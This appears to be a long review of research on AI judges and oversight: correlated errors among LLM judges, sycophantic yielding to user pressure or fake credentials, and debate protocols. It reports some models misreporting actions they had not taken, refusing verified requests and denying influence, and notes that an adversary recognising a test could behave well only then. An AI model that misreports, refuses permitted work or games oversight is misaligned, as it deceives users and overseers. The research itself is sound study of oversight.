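Language models share many of their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

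Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern with a different measure in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They compared how often two models agreed with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree. Although they paired each of 130 models only with models from other developers, more capable models still made more similar mistakes.

Shared errors also affect the scores a judge gives. If the judge would give the same wrong answer as the model it is judging, it marks that answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated weaker models for this reason, and underrated stronger ones, whose right answers they could not recognise. In one case from Goel and colleagues, a large Qwen judge passed 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice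 version of the questions (51% against 41%). After controlling for accuracy, Goel and colleagues still found a relationship between a judge's scores and its similarity to the model being judged.

A standard formula from survey statistics converts the average correlation between errors, ρ, into a number of independent judges:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) estimated how many independent votes a panel of nine models from seven families was worth. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were worth about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, while nine independent judges of the same accuracy would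 have been right 99.99% of the time.

Kohli deliberately included many items that people disagree on, and counted the majority answer of 100 annotators as correct. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable minority readings. But the panel was also worth only about two votes when it chose the better of two responses, a task closer to what AI judges usually do.

Newer, more accurate judges seem to make more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies. Each was right on more than 90% of the comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Ten judges made from five smaller open-weight models, each with two prompts, had a correlation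 of only 0.21 and were worth 3.5 votes. The correlation between the frontier judges hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the questions were for the open-weight models. They don't know what causes it.

It is unclear how much a developer gains by choosing judges from different companies. In *SynthAVE* (2026), judges from the same model family had an error correlation of 0.53, compared with 0.34 for judges from different families. Hossain and colleagues found almost no difference between Gemini judges and frontier judges from different providers. Mixing levels of capability helped more. Frontier and open-weight judges had a correlation of 0.07, and adding five open-weight judges to six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8.

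Even so, the mixed panel was right on 91.5% of the comparisons by majority vote, while the three highly correlated frontier judges were right on 93.3%. The formula measures how much votes duplicate each other, not how accurate they are. The mixed panel did better on a set of safety comparisons, where the frontier judges had a smaller advantage.

All of these studies count verdicts. Two critics whose verdicts are highly correlated may still give different reasons, and a judge can check each reason, so correlation is most harmful when the judge only counts objections.

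### Separating sensitivity from bias

The rates so far describe advisers. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions under uncertainty, describes the judge in a similar way. Let H be the share of right advice to which the judge yields, and F the share of wrong advice. Sensitivity and response bias are then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

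where z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

The formulas assume that the judge has some degree of conviction that each piece of advice is right, and yields if that conviction exceeds a threshold. Conviction varies, but is higher on average when the advice is right than when it is wrong. The difference between these two averages, in standard deviations, is d'. The position of the threshold relative to their midpoint is c. The judge yields readily if c is negative and is reluctant to yield if c is positive.

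The table compares three judges. The last two columns show how many mistakes each would make on 100 pieces of advice, depending on how much of the advice is right.

| Judge | Yields to right advice | Yields to wrong advice | d' | c | Mistakes if 80 are right | Mistakes if 20 are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discerning | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 18 | 12 |
| Gullible | 99% | 95% | 0.68 | −1.99 | 20 | 76 |
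| Stubborn | 5% | 1% | 0.68 | 1.99 | 76 | 20 |

The gullible judge would score highest on a test that measured only how often judges accept valid corrections, and the stubborn judge on one that measured only resistance to bad advice, even though the two are equally poor at telling good advice from bad. The gullible judge also does almost as well as the discerning one when most advice is right, so a developer who tested it only with a good adviser could easily miss its gullibility.

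The best threshold depends on how much of the advice is right, so some bias can reduce mistakes. When 80 of 100 pieces of advice are right, the discerning judge is too cautious. If it yielded to 96% of right advice and 34% of wrong advice, it would have the same d' but make about 10 mistakes instead of 18. A developer who considers accepting wrong advice worse than rejecting right advice would want a higher threshold. Telling a judge to be more sceptical can therefore reduce its mistakes without making it more discerning, or increase them if it was already sceptical enough.

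Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, applied these measures to language models under pressure from simulated users. They kept only questions that a model answered consistently, then had the user argue for a different answer. H is the share of wrong answers on which the model gave way, and F is the share of right answers on which it did. They caution that a high d' on these questions isn't direct evidence that a model recognises a valid correction. One reason is that a model may be less sure of its wrong answers, and may give them up more easily whatever the user says.

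### What incentives do to a message

An adviser's error rates can depend on what it gains from the judge's decision. Economists call a message cheap talk if sending it doesn't directly reduce the sender's payoff, it commits the sender to nothing and it can't be verified. The standard model, from Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), has an informed sender and a receiver whose decision affects them both.

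Suppose an adviser knows the quality of an essay, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The judge does best when its score matches the quality, while the adviser does best when the score is 0.1 too high. Both lose in proportion to the square of the distance from their preferred score. If the judge believed precise reports, the adviser would add 0.1 to each. A judge that expected this would subtract 0.1, and the adviser would then add more.

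Crawford and Sobel proved that when neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the sender reveals only which of several intervals the truth lies in. In this example there can be at most two intervals, with the boundary at 0.3. The adviser reports "low" or "high", and the judge gives a score of 0.15 or 0.65. If the quality is exactly 0.3, the adviser would like a score of 0.4, which is halfway between those scores, so either message suits it equally well. Below 0.3 it prefers the score of 0.15, and above 0.3 it prefers 0.65, so it has no reason to lie. If the adviser wanted a score only 0.05 above the true quality, three intervals would be possible. If it wanted a score 0.25 or more above, its messages would carry no information.

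*Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture notes by Sobel (2007), lists two conditions for cheap-talk messages to be informative. The sender and receiver must have some interest in common, and what the sender wants the receiver to do must depend on what the sender knows. A critic rewarded whenever the judge rejects an answer, as in the debates that Kenton and colleagues ran, fails the second condition, so its unsupported objections and any credentials it claims are uninformative.

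A judge learns more if it can verify what the adviser sends. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which people can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose each author can prove that their essay is at least as good as it really is. Authors with the best essays will do so, which makes the best of the remaining essays look worse than they are, so their authors provide proof too. This continues down the scale until the judge can infer that an essay without proof is poor.

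The argument relies on the judge knowing what evidence the adviser could have produced. Otherwise, the adviser can mislead the judge with true statements, even if the judge verifies each one. Fang, Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an investigator with pharmaceutical funding who truthfully reports that some patients improved but omits that most did not.

Small changes to the cheap-talk model can make messages more informative. Sobel considers a sender who loses a little by lying, and a population in which a few senders always tell the truth. In the standard example, either change favours the equilibrium in which messages convey the most. This lends some support to Michaelian's view that the drawbacks of lying keep people fairly honest, though a biased sender still reveals only a range in which the truth lies.

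### A rational model of vigilance

Crawford and Sobel's receiver knows what the sender wants. Oktar and colleagues model a listener who may have to work it out. In their model, a speaker's recommendation depends on a mixture of two rewards:

$$R_{\text{joint}} = \lambda R_L + (1 - \lambda) R_S$$

where R_L is what the listener gains by following the advice, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ is the speaker's benevolence, from 0 for complete selfishness to 1 for complete altruism. Speakers usually choose the recommendation with the highest joint reward. The listener reasons backwards from the recommendation to how good the option is likely to be.

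Suppose someone recommends a credit card that is worth either 1 or 0 to the listener, and earns a referral bonus worth 1. If the recommender is a stranger with a benevolence of 0.1, recommending a good card is worth 1 to the stranger and recommending a bad one is worth 0.9. These values are nearly the same, so the recommendation is weak evidence that the card is good. For a friend with a benevolence of 0.7, the values are 1 and 0.3, so the recommendation is much stronger evidence. Without the bonus, even the stranger would gain nothing from recommending a bad card.

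Oktar and colleagues tested this on 77 people, who rated a card recommended by a stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a partner. The bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. As the model predicts, participants placed more trust in people closer to them, and larger bonuses made them more sceptical.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* reports two larger experiments. In one, with 626 people, the model's predictions closely matched average ratings for credit cards, houses and medicines, with correlations of at least 0.94. But a much simpler rule, which subtracts the speaker's incentive from their benevolence, explained just as much of the variation in individual answers. The other experiment, with 555 people, tested the model against this rule by having the speaker and listener gain together, for example by splitting a bonus. Larger incentives then increased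 trust, as the model predicted, while the simple rule predicted a decrease.

Whether an adviser has a stake therefore matters less than whether that stake is aligned with the judge's. Raising a critic's reward for helping the judge reach the right verdict makes its advice more credible, because the critic has more reason to be informative, whereas raising its reward for persuading the judge makes its advice less credible. Judges can make this distinction only if they know how the critic is rewarded. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used the formal model as a standard for language models, which came fairly close to it in simple vignettes but not with real sponsored adverts.

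### Numbers that the judge doesn't have

A judge rarely has the inputs that all these calculations need. Suppose a developer tests a critic on 20 answers known to be right, and it objects to two. The best estimate of its false-objection rate is 10%, but with so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 32%. In the original example, the chance of error after an objection could then be anywhere from 52% to 97%, even if the developer knew exactly how often the critic objects to wrong answers.

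Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate how accurate judges are and which mistakes they share. A developer could do the same for critics. But the estimates hold only while the critic behaves as it did on the examples. More training can change its error rates, and an adversary that recognises a test can give good advice only during the test.

A judge doesn't need to know an adviser's error rates if it can use checks that work against any adviser. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) models a person who accepts a language model's claim only after it passes enough checks. Suppose the model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts, but the schedule violates a quarter of its requirements. If the person picks a requirement at random each time and checks it correctly, the schedule has a 4% chance of passing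 eleven checks. The model can't improve those odds with a better argument, because it doesn't control which requirements the person picks.

More checks also give a true claim more chances to fail. If the person wrongly fails 2% of requirements that are in fact satisfied, a perfect schedule passes all eleven checks only about 80% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee also requires a limit on how often a check passes a false claim and a limit on how often the person makes a mistake. For the schedule, selecting requirements at random provides the first limit, provided the person knows how widespread a problem would be. If only one requirement in 1,000 were violated, eleven checks would almost certainly miss it. For a research proposal, it isn't clear what the complete list of requirements would be.

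## Tests of whether models weigh who is speaking

A judge that followed Bayes' rule would change its beliefs more in response to an adviser that is usually right than to one that guesses. To test whether language models do this, researchers keep the advice the same and change only the speaker. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) added a hint to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. The hint read "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", where X was one of the four options, right or wrong. Other versions replaced the professor with "my friend" or "my dog".

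The experiment used three small open-weight models, Qwen 3.5-2B, Gemma 4-E2B and SmolLM3-3B, which reasoned about each question before answering. Guo and colleagues asked Qwen and Gemma each of 800 questions 500 times without a hint and 500 times with each hint, to measure how a hint changed the probability of every option. They asked SmolLM3 each question 200 times in each condition.

### A dog's opinion as evidence

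The results are easiest to describe in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. Adding a fixed amount to an answer's log-odds multiplies its odds by a fixed number. Guo and colleagues found that a hint from a given speaker raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by roughly the same amount on average, whether the model had been choosing that answer 10% of the time or 90%. The other options lost ground in proportion to each other. This pattern is called an exponential tilt:

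$$P_{\text{hint}}(j) \propto \begin{cases} P(j)\,e^{\Delta} & \text{if } j \text{ is the suggested answer} \\ P(j) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

For Qwen, the shift Δ in the log-odds of the suggested answer averaged 3.86 when the speaker was a professor and 2.40 when it was a dog. Suppose Qwen chooses A, B, C and D with probabilities of 20%, 40%, 30% and 10%, and the dog suggests A. The hint multiplies the odds of A by e^2.40, or about 11, which raises them from 0.25 to about 2.8. The probability of A rises to 73%, and B, C and D share the remaining 27% in the same proportions as before. The same hint from a professor would raise the probability of A to 92%.

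Bayes' rule also multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, so the models responded as if each speaker had a fixed ratio. That is reasonable for a speaker of known reliability, but the ratios were far too high. On a four-option question, a ratio of 11 would be appropriate for an adviser that is correct 79% of the time. In one transcript, Qwen wrote, "I must trust the Dog's intuition."

A more charitable reading is that a model might take the sentence as the user's own suggestion in a silly form, since people don't normally report their dog's views on exam questions. A friend's hint had almost the same effect as the dog's, which fits this reading. If it is correct, the models were following the user in both cases.

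The speaker explained only part of the shift. Answers shifted much more on some questions than on others, and mostly on the same questions whoever was speaking. Across questions, the dog's effect on Qwen correlated at 0.86 with the friend's. Guo and colleagues could therefore model the shift as one number for the speaker plus one for the combination of question and suggested answer. So someone could use harmless hints to find the questions on which a model is easiest to mislead.

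### Speakers known to be unreliable

Guo and colleagues also told Qwen and Gemma how accurate a speaker was. They described a predictor that is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random, and they said it had picked, for example, D. The predictor names D with probability r if D is right and (1 − r)/3 if another option is right, so the likelihood ratio is 3r/(1 − r). Bayes' rule requires the log-odds of D to shift by the logarithm of this ratio.

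| Stated accuracy | Shift required by Bayes' rule | Qwen's average shift | Gemma's average shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | rule the answer out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

A predictor that is right 25% of the time on four-option questions is guessing, so its choice shouldn't affect a model's answer, but both models moved towards it. They even moved towards answers from a predictor that is never right. With that hint, Qwen chose the suggested answer 79% of the time, up from 49% without a hint. Qwen barely discounted bad advice, but it didn't overrate good advice, since its shift at a stated accuracy of 95% was almost exactly right.

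The models could move away from an answer when the hint rejected it directly. When the hint was that a professor thought the answer was not X, the log-odds of X fell by 3.1 for Qwen and 1.5 for Gemma. But the models failed to infer that an answer was doubtful when the speaker was unreliable. Three-year-olds made a similar mistake when they believed a puppet after hearing that it always lied.

When the speaker became "a malicious actor trying to mislead you", the average shift fell to 0.44 in both models, far less than for the dog. The description therefore had a large effect, but the shift was still in the wrong direction for a deliberate lie. This is partly excusable because the prompt described what the actor thinks, not what the actor says, and someone who intends to mislead can still know the right answer.

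A warning reduced the influence of hints on Qwen but did not eliminate it. Guo and colleagues placed hints inside a mock passage from an external question-and-answer page, then added a sentence telling the model that the passage was untrusted and that it should not rely on the suggested answer. The professor's effect on Qwen fell from 3.67 to 1.71, which still multiplies the odds by more than five. The way a hint was presented also mattered. On the same questions, the dog's effect on Gemma rose from 1.91 in a plain sentence to 3.18 in the mock passage.

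Training may be responsible. If a developer rewards a model for giving the suggested answer and penalises it for departing from its original behaviour, the best policy is to multiply the original odds of the suggested answer by the same factor for every speaker (an exponential tilt). Guo and colleagues trained a small model on artificial questions with hints from two sources, only one of them informative, and rewarded it equally for following either. The model learned to move substantially towards the uninformative source's hints, though less than towards the informative source's. They present this only as a candidate explanation because they had no access to the checkpoints from Qwen's or Gemma's training.

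These models have only a few billion parameters, and larger ones may be harder to sway. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 open models with 1 to 30 billion parameters respond to differently worded statements of belief. Bigger models tended to follow the context less, as did models trained to follow instructions. Some wordings persuaded the models more consistently than others. The sizes of the shifts for Qwen and Gemma are therefore a poor guide to how much a frontier judge would shift, but the test with stated accuracies would be worth repeating on one.

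### Experts, friends and other models

An AI judge is more likely to get advice from another model than from a person. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) compared the two sources. They asked four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1, to answer 900 yes-or-no questions on reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgement. Each prompt included a single answer attributed to one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other LLMs. That answer had an even chance of being right, whoever it was attributed to.

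When nine experts gave the same wrong answer to a reading question, the models repeated it 36.5% of the time, compared with 16.0% when the nine advisers were LLMs. Friends had about as much influence as LLMs. The models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong without advice, so nine mistaken LLMs added about five percentage points and nine mistaken experts added about 25. The gap between experts and LLMs was similar for the other two kinds of question.

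Bajaj and Tiganj also tested cases where one person disagreed with one LLM. The models rarely changed their original answer. When the person was an expert, they did so on only 7% of the reading questions, but 91% of those changes were towards the expert. When the person was a friend, only 40% of the changes were towards the friend.

Preferring experts is reasonable, since they usually do know more than friends and the prompts gave no sign that the labels were uninformative. Even the size of the effect is defensible. When nine experts gave the wrong answer to a reading question, they shifted Llama's log-odds towards it by 7.97 on average, while nine LLMs shifted them by 3.70. Those shifts would be appropriate for nine independent advisers if each expert were right 71% of the time and each LLM 60%. A lower figure for LLMs makes some sense, because models share so many of their errors. The danger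 is that an adviser that controls its own label could claim to be an expert and gain the extra influence without knowing more.

A model's own earlier answer can also influence it. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked models to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then gave the model the answer of a fictional second LLM, along with its supposed accuracy. In some conditions the model could see its first answer, and in others "xx" replaced it. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when it could see the first one and 32.5% when it couldn't. Part of this gap is chance, since a model that can't see its first answer has to choose again and may randomly choose differently.

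Kumaran and colleagues also compared the models with Bayes' rule. If a model is 75% sure of its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 56%, so it should keep its answer. The models gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them compared with advice that agreed. They could therefore overreact to criticism and still be too reluctant to change an answer they could see. Showing a judge its own first verdict beside a critique will probably make it less willing to change that verdict, whether or not the critique is right.

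### Yielding to right and wrong corrections

A model that changes its answer often may be gullible, or it may have a lot of mistakes to correct. Basta and colleagues separated these possibilities in tests of seven models: GPT-6 Luna and Luna Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B, and three sizes of Ministral 3. They gave each model questions that it had answered the same way four times, on subjects such as law, health and mathematics. A simulated user argued for a wrong answer when the model was right, and for the right answer when it was wrong.

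The user applied the same pressure in both cases by simply disagreeing, claiming expertise, repeating itself or citing a textbook, but it never gave a reason. A typical message was "That's not right. I'm a licensed professional in this field," followed by a request to change the answer. As a control, the user sometimes only asked the model to double-check.

The two GPT-6 models abandoned right answers in at most 25% of conversations. The Ministral models did so in 53% to 81%, depending on the model and the kind of pressure, and DeepSeek did so in 55% to 97%. Llama gave in to the user in 96% to 100% of conversations, whether the user was right or wrong, but it changed only 4% of its right answers when asked to double-check. A test that used only valid corrections would have given Llama a nearly perfect score.

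The GPT-6 models had a sensitivity (d') of 1.5 to 1.8 in telling right corrections from wrong ones. The Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9 under every kind of pressure, and Llama yielded too often for a reliable estimate. A model with a d' of 1.6 and no bias toward accepting or rejecting corrections would accept 79% of right ones and 21% of wrong ones. With a d' of 0.9, it would accept 67% of right ones and 33% of wrong ones.

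Citations did more harm than forceful wording. Compared with plain disagreement, they made five of the seven models more likely to yield, and they made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling right corrections from wrong ones. The second result is surprising because users who were right cited real textbooks, such as *Introduction to Algorithms*, and users who were wrong cited invented ones. A model that recognised the real books could have used them to tell the corrections apart.

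Stronger wording made only one model, Ministral 14B, more likely to give way, and made both GPT-6 models less likely to do so. In conversations where the pressure increased over several turns, models were almost always most likely to give way at the first challenge.

Basta and colleagues then tried to improve the models with an instruction they call evidence-gated revision. It told a model to treat insistence, claims of expertise and reports that others agree as reasons to recheck its answer, not to change it. The model was to change its answer only if a specific argument or fact held up when it reworked the problem, and to ask for reasons if the user gave none. They tested the instruction on GPT-6 Luna, Llama and Ministral 3B.

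The instruction mostly changed how readily the models yielded. When a wrong user claimed authority, Llama yielded in 11% of conversations, down from 97%. But it also yielded less often when the user was right, in 38% of conversations, down from 99%. If 20 of 100 corrections were right, the instruction would cut Llama's mistakes from about 78 to 21, but if 80 were right, it would raise them from about 20 to 52.

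Llama was the only model whose d' improved. When the comparison was a plain warning not to simply agree with the user, the improvement held only for citations. Basta and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to Llama no longer yielding nearly every time. GPT-6 Luna became more reluctant to accept any correction and no better at discriminating. Ministral 3B barely changed how often it yielded. But the user gave no reasons, so a rule about weighing reasons had little to apply to. The instruction might help more when a judge receives an actual critique.

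The speaker in these tests was a user, not an advising model. Developers train chat models to be helpful to users, and the pressuring messages asked the model to change its answer, except when the user merely repeated an answer. The models may therefore have yielded partly out of obedience. A judge that receives a critic's objection as material to evaluate might yield less, even if it is no better at recognising a good objection.

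### What the speaker stands to gain

An adviser's incentives matter as well as its competence. Wu and colleagues tested whether models distinguish advice from information that nobody meant to share. Two players estimated how many more blue circles than yellow ones were in an image, and the second player had the harder images. The second player then saw either a number the first had offered as advice or the first player's actual answer, obtained by spying. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, like people, moved their estimates further towards the spied answer. They also moved them further when the players won together than when they competed. But when the models reasoned step by step, they usually moved more than 60% of the way towards the other player's number, while people moved about a third.

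Wu and colleagues gave each model recommendations of credit cards, houses and medicines, and asked it to rate how trustworthy the speaker was, how much the speaker gained, and how good the product probably was. They then compared the third rating with what the rational model of vigilance predicts from the other two. The correlations ranged from 0.79 to 0.91 for four large models without special training in reasoning. Reasoning models did worse, with about 0.7 for OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and 0.33 for DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1 did poorly mainly when it was helping a user who had received the recommendation, where its correlation was −0.14, compared with 0.79 when it received the recommendation itself. This kind of failure could matter for AI judges, many of which evaluate messages on someone else's behalf.

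In 300 real sponsorship segments from YouTube, the correlations fell below 0.2. A one-sentence instruction to consider why the channel was recommending the product raised them to 0.31 at most. The models did better on short transcripts than on long ones, which suggests that other details distracted them from the speaker's motives. An AI judge reading a long technical critique could have the same difficulty.

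The test measures whether a model's ratings are consistent with each other, so a low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the adverts fooled the models. All the YouTube channels also had a sponsor, so their incentives may have varied less than those in the vignettes, which would tend to lower the correlation. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

*Beyond Skepticism* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to teachers' motives and reports that a prompt based on a model of teaching improves vigilance. Its comparisons are not reliable evidence, because its correlations for ten existing models on a tutoring task match, to three decimal places, those that Wu and colleagues found for product recommendations.

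### Claims that arrive as assumptions

Speakers don't always state the claims they want a listener to accept. Someone who asks how long a fast takes to cure diabetes assumes that fasting cures it, and a listener who replies with a number of days tacitly accepts that premise. Linguists call this accommodation. It is usually helpful, because conversations would make little progress if people disputed every premise.

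*Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) uses this idea to explain why language models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. It attributes the failure to pragmatics, the way listeners interpret a remark in its context. A model could therefore fail to object to a belief even when it can identify that belief as false. According to Guo and colleagues' summary of the work, cues about the speaker's reliability also affect whether a model challenges a belief.

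Critiques also contain assumptions. Suppose a critic writes, "Because the counter never resets, the program fails the second test." A judge might work out that such a counter would make the program fail, and agree with the critic without looking at the code to see whether the counter resets.

### Keeping track of who said what

A language model can in principle look up who said what while the conversation remains in its context. In *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026) tested how well six open models from the Gemma and Llama families do this. In some trials the user supplied both words of a pair, and in others the user supplied the first and the model added the second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or itself.

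When Ranjan and colleagues asked immediately who had produced a word, the models always recognised their own words. The models sometimes misattributed the user's words, mostly after failing to copy them correctly. The researchers then had the models go through a short block of at most 20 word pairs before asking about any of them. Accuracy fell to 66.4% for the user's words and 47.6% for the models' own, when guessing would give 50%.

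Without feedback, the models attributed 76% of the user's words to the user, but also 62% of their own. They were mostly biased towards answering "the user" and had little ability to tell the sources apart. Treating these averages as the results of one model gives a d' of about 0.4. When Ranjan and colleagues told the models after each answer whether it was right, the bias disappeared, but accuracy was only about 57% for both sources (a d' of about 0.3). The models differed widely, but on average feedback seems to have worked much like the instruction to demand evidence, by changing how readily the models gave one answer without improving their discrimination. In the delayed test, the models' confidence didn't predict whether they were right.

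A judge in a debate has a harder task, because it has to keep apart the claims of an author, a critic and perhaps its own notes, while the experiment had only two sources. But the experiment's words were easy to confuse because they had no argument or point of view attached, so models may track debaters better than they track isolated words.

A developer also can't always tell from a judge's explanation what influenced it. After their conversations, Basta and colleagues asked each model whether the user's message had changed its answer. Most models usually acknowledged that it had, but Ministral 8B denied this in 30.5% of the cases in which it had abandoned a right answer. However, the human coders who checked these classifications often disagreed with each other.

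### Advice that offers nothing to check

Most of these experiments deliberately use advice without reasons. If a professor's hint came with a better argument than a dog's, researchers couldn't tell whether the model had followed the professor or the argument. When the hints are identical, any difference in the model's response must come from the label identifying the source. But the model can then judge the advice only by that label and its own knowledge of the subject. A judge may rely less on who wrote a critique when the critique names a line of code it can check. Alternatively, a fluent but mistaken explanation may sway the judge more than any credential.

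Basta and colleagues ran one test in which the models could rely on a verification result instead of the user's word. The models acted as customer-support agents and were allowed to change the email address on an account only if the system reported that the user had passed verification. Users claimed authority, cited sources, said that others agreed with them, or kept insisting. In 960 conversations each, five of the seven models never made the change without valid verification, and they carried out at least 98% of verified requests. The five included DeepSeek and Llama, which had been easy to talk out of correct answers.

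Ministral 3B broke the rule in 58 of 672 conversations, and 45 of those followed a claim of authority. Ministral 8B rarely broke it, but refused about half of the verified requests and told some verified users that it had made a change when it hadn't.

The success of the other five suggests that a model can ignore a speaker's claims when it has a better basis for deciding. But the test made the decision easy, because the system supplied the relevant fact through a separate channel and a written policy specified what to do with it. For most of the models, the researchers also kept only scenarios that the model had handled correctly without pressure. A judge reading a critique usually has to work out the facts itself from text whose author may want a particular verdict.

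## Debate experiments: judges who hear two opposing models

A judge that reads a single critique has to find any faults in it without help, but in a debate the judge also hears from a model that gains by pointing them out. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train models on questions that are too hard for people to judge directly. In this zero-sum game, two models state their answers to a question and take turns making short statements, and a judge then decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

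The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a model does best by telling the truth, because its opponent can expose anything else. Irving and colleagues treat the claim as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

"AI Safety via Debate" gives an example in which the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to settle the last point in dispute, not compare every destination or hear every argument. But a judge who stopped earlier would have missed the passport problem or Bob's answer to it.

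Counting prime numbers shows how much work this can save. There are 31 primes up to 128. Suppose Alice claims there are 32. She must also say how many of them are at most 64, which puts the extra prime in one half of the range or the other. Bob names the half with the false count, Alice divides that half in two, and after seven divisions they disagree about a single number, say 91. The judge checks it, finds that 91 is 7 × 13, and rules against Alice. For a range of a billion, they would need about 30 divisions, and the judge would still test only one number.

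Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this. With perfect debaters, a judge limited to quick computations can settle any question in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. If only one model argues, the same judge can settle only questions in NP, where a correct "yes" has a proof that is quick to check. They call this an analogy, since real models can't solve everything in PSPACE and human judges aren't algorithms.

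In Irving and colleagues' first experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a classifier that couldn't see the rest of the image. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. The programs could choose misleading pixels but couldn't fake them. Irving and colleagues consider that restriction essential, because debating whether a coin landed heads or tails is useless if nobody ever shows the coin.

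### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob could catch Alice's lie about primes because he knew every count. A dishonest debater can avoid being caught by making an argument too complicated to refute. Suppose Alice supports a false answer with 100 steps, one of which is false, and finding the false step would take more computation than either model can do. Bob may know that it exists, but he can only guess which step to challenge, with a 1% chance of being right. This is the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes described in 2020 after it arose in experiments.

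*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure in which Bob gives each step a probability of being true, instead of having to find the flaw. Alice must then pick a step and claim that his probability is too high or too low, and they debate that step in the same way. If neither of them can locate the flaw, Alice can't show any particular estimate is wrong, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that Bob can do this with not much more computation than Alice uses.

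The drawback is that some correct arguments lose too. Suppose an argument needs all 100 of its steps to be true, and they are. If Bob gives each step a 99% chance and the steps are independent, the whole argument has only a 37% chance of being right, yet Alice can show only that each estimate was one percentage point too low. An honest Alice is therefore sure to win only if her argument is stable, which means that small changes in the probabilities of its steps have little effect on the conclusion. A program backed by many overlapping tests could meet this condition, because no single test has to be conclusive. When no stable argument exists, the procedure rejects the claim, which makes it less useful but not less safe. (A revision in July 2026 corrected the definition of stability, which had caused an error in the main theorem.)

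These guarantees assume that the human judgments at the end of the debate are correct. The procedure has also been tested less in experiments than older forms of debate. UK AISI points out that the best-known experiments used procedures closer to the original form of debate.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

In an early test with human judges, Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), human debaters could read and quote a story hidden from the judge. Here, however, judges were more accurate after hearing two debaters than after questioning one consultant. Many of the remaining mistakes came from judges who ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing their minds. Michael and colleagues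 suggest making judges wait for another round.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) replaced the human debaters with language models. Debate helped both human and model judges, and more persuasive debaters helped them more. Human judges were more accurate than model judges in every procedure.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested model judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate again beat consultancy, but it reliably beat letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see. Results on other tasks were mixed.

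Consultancy was a fairly weak baseline for debate to beat, because the consultants in these experiments argued for the wrong answer half the time. A judge who believed every consultant would be right only 50% of the time, whereas in a debate one debater always argues for the right answer. A developer whose adviser is usually right would gain less by adding an opposing model.

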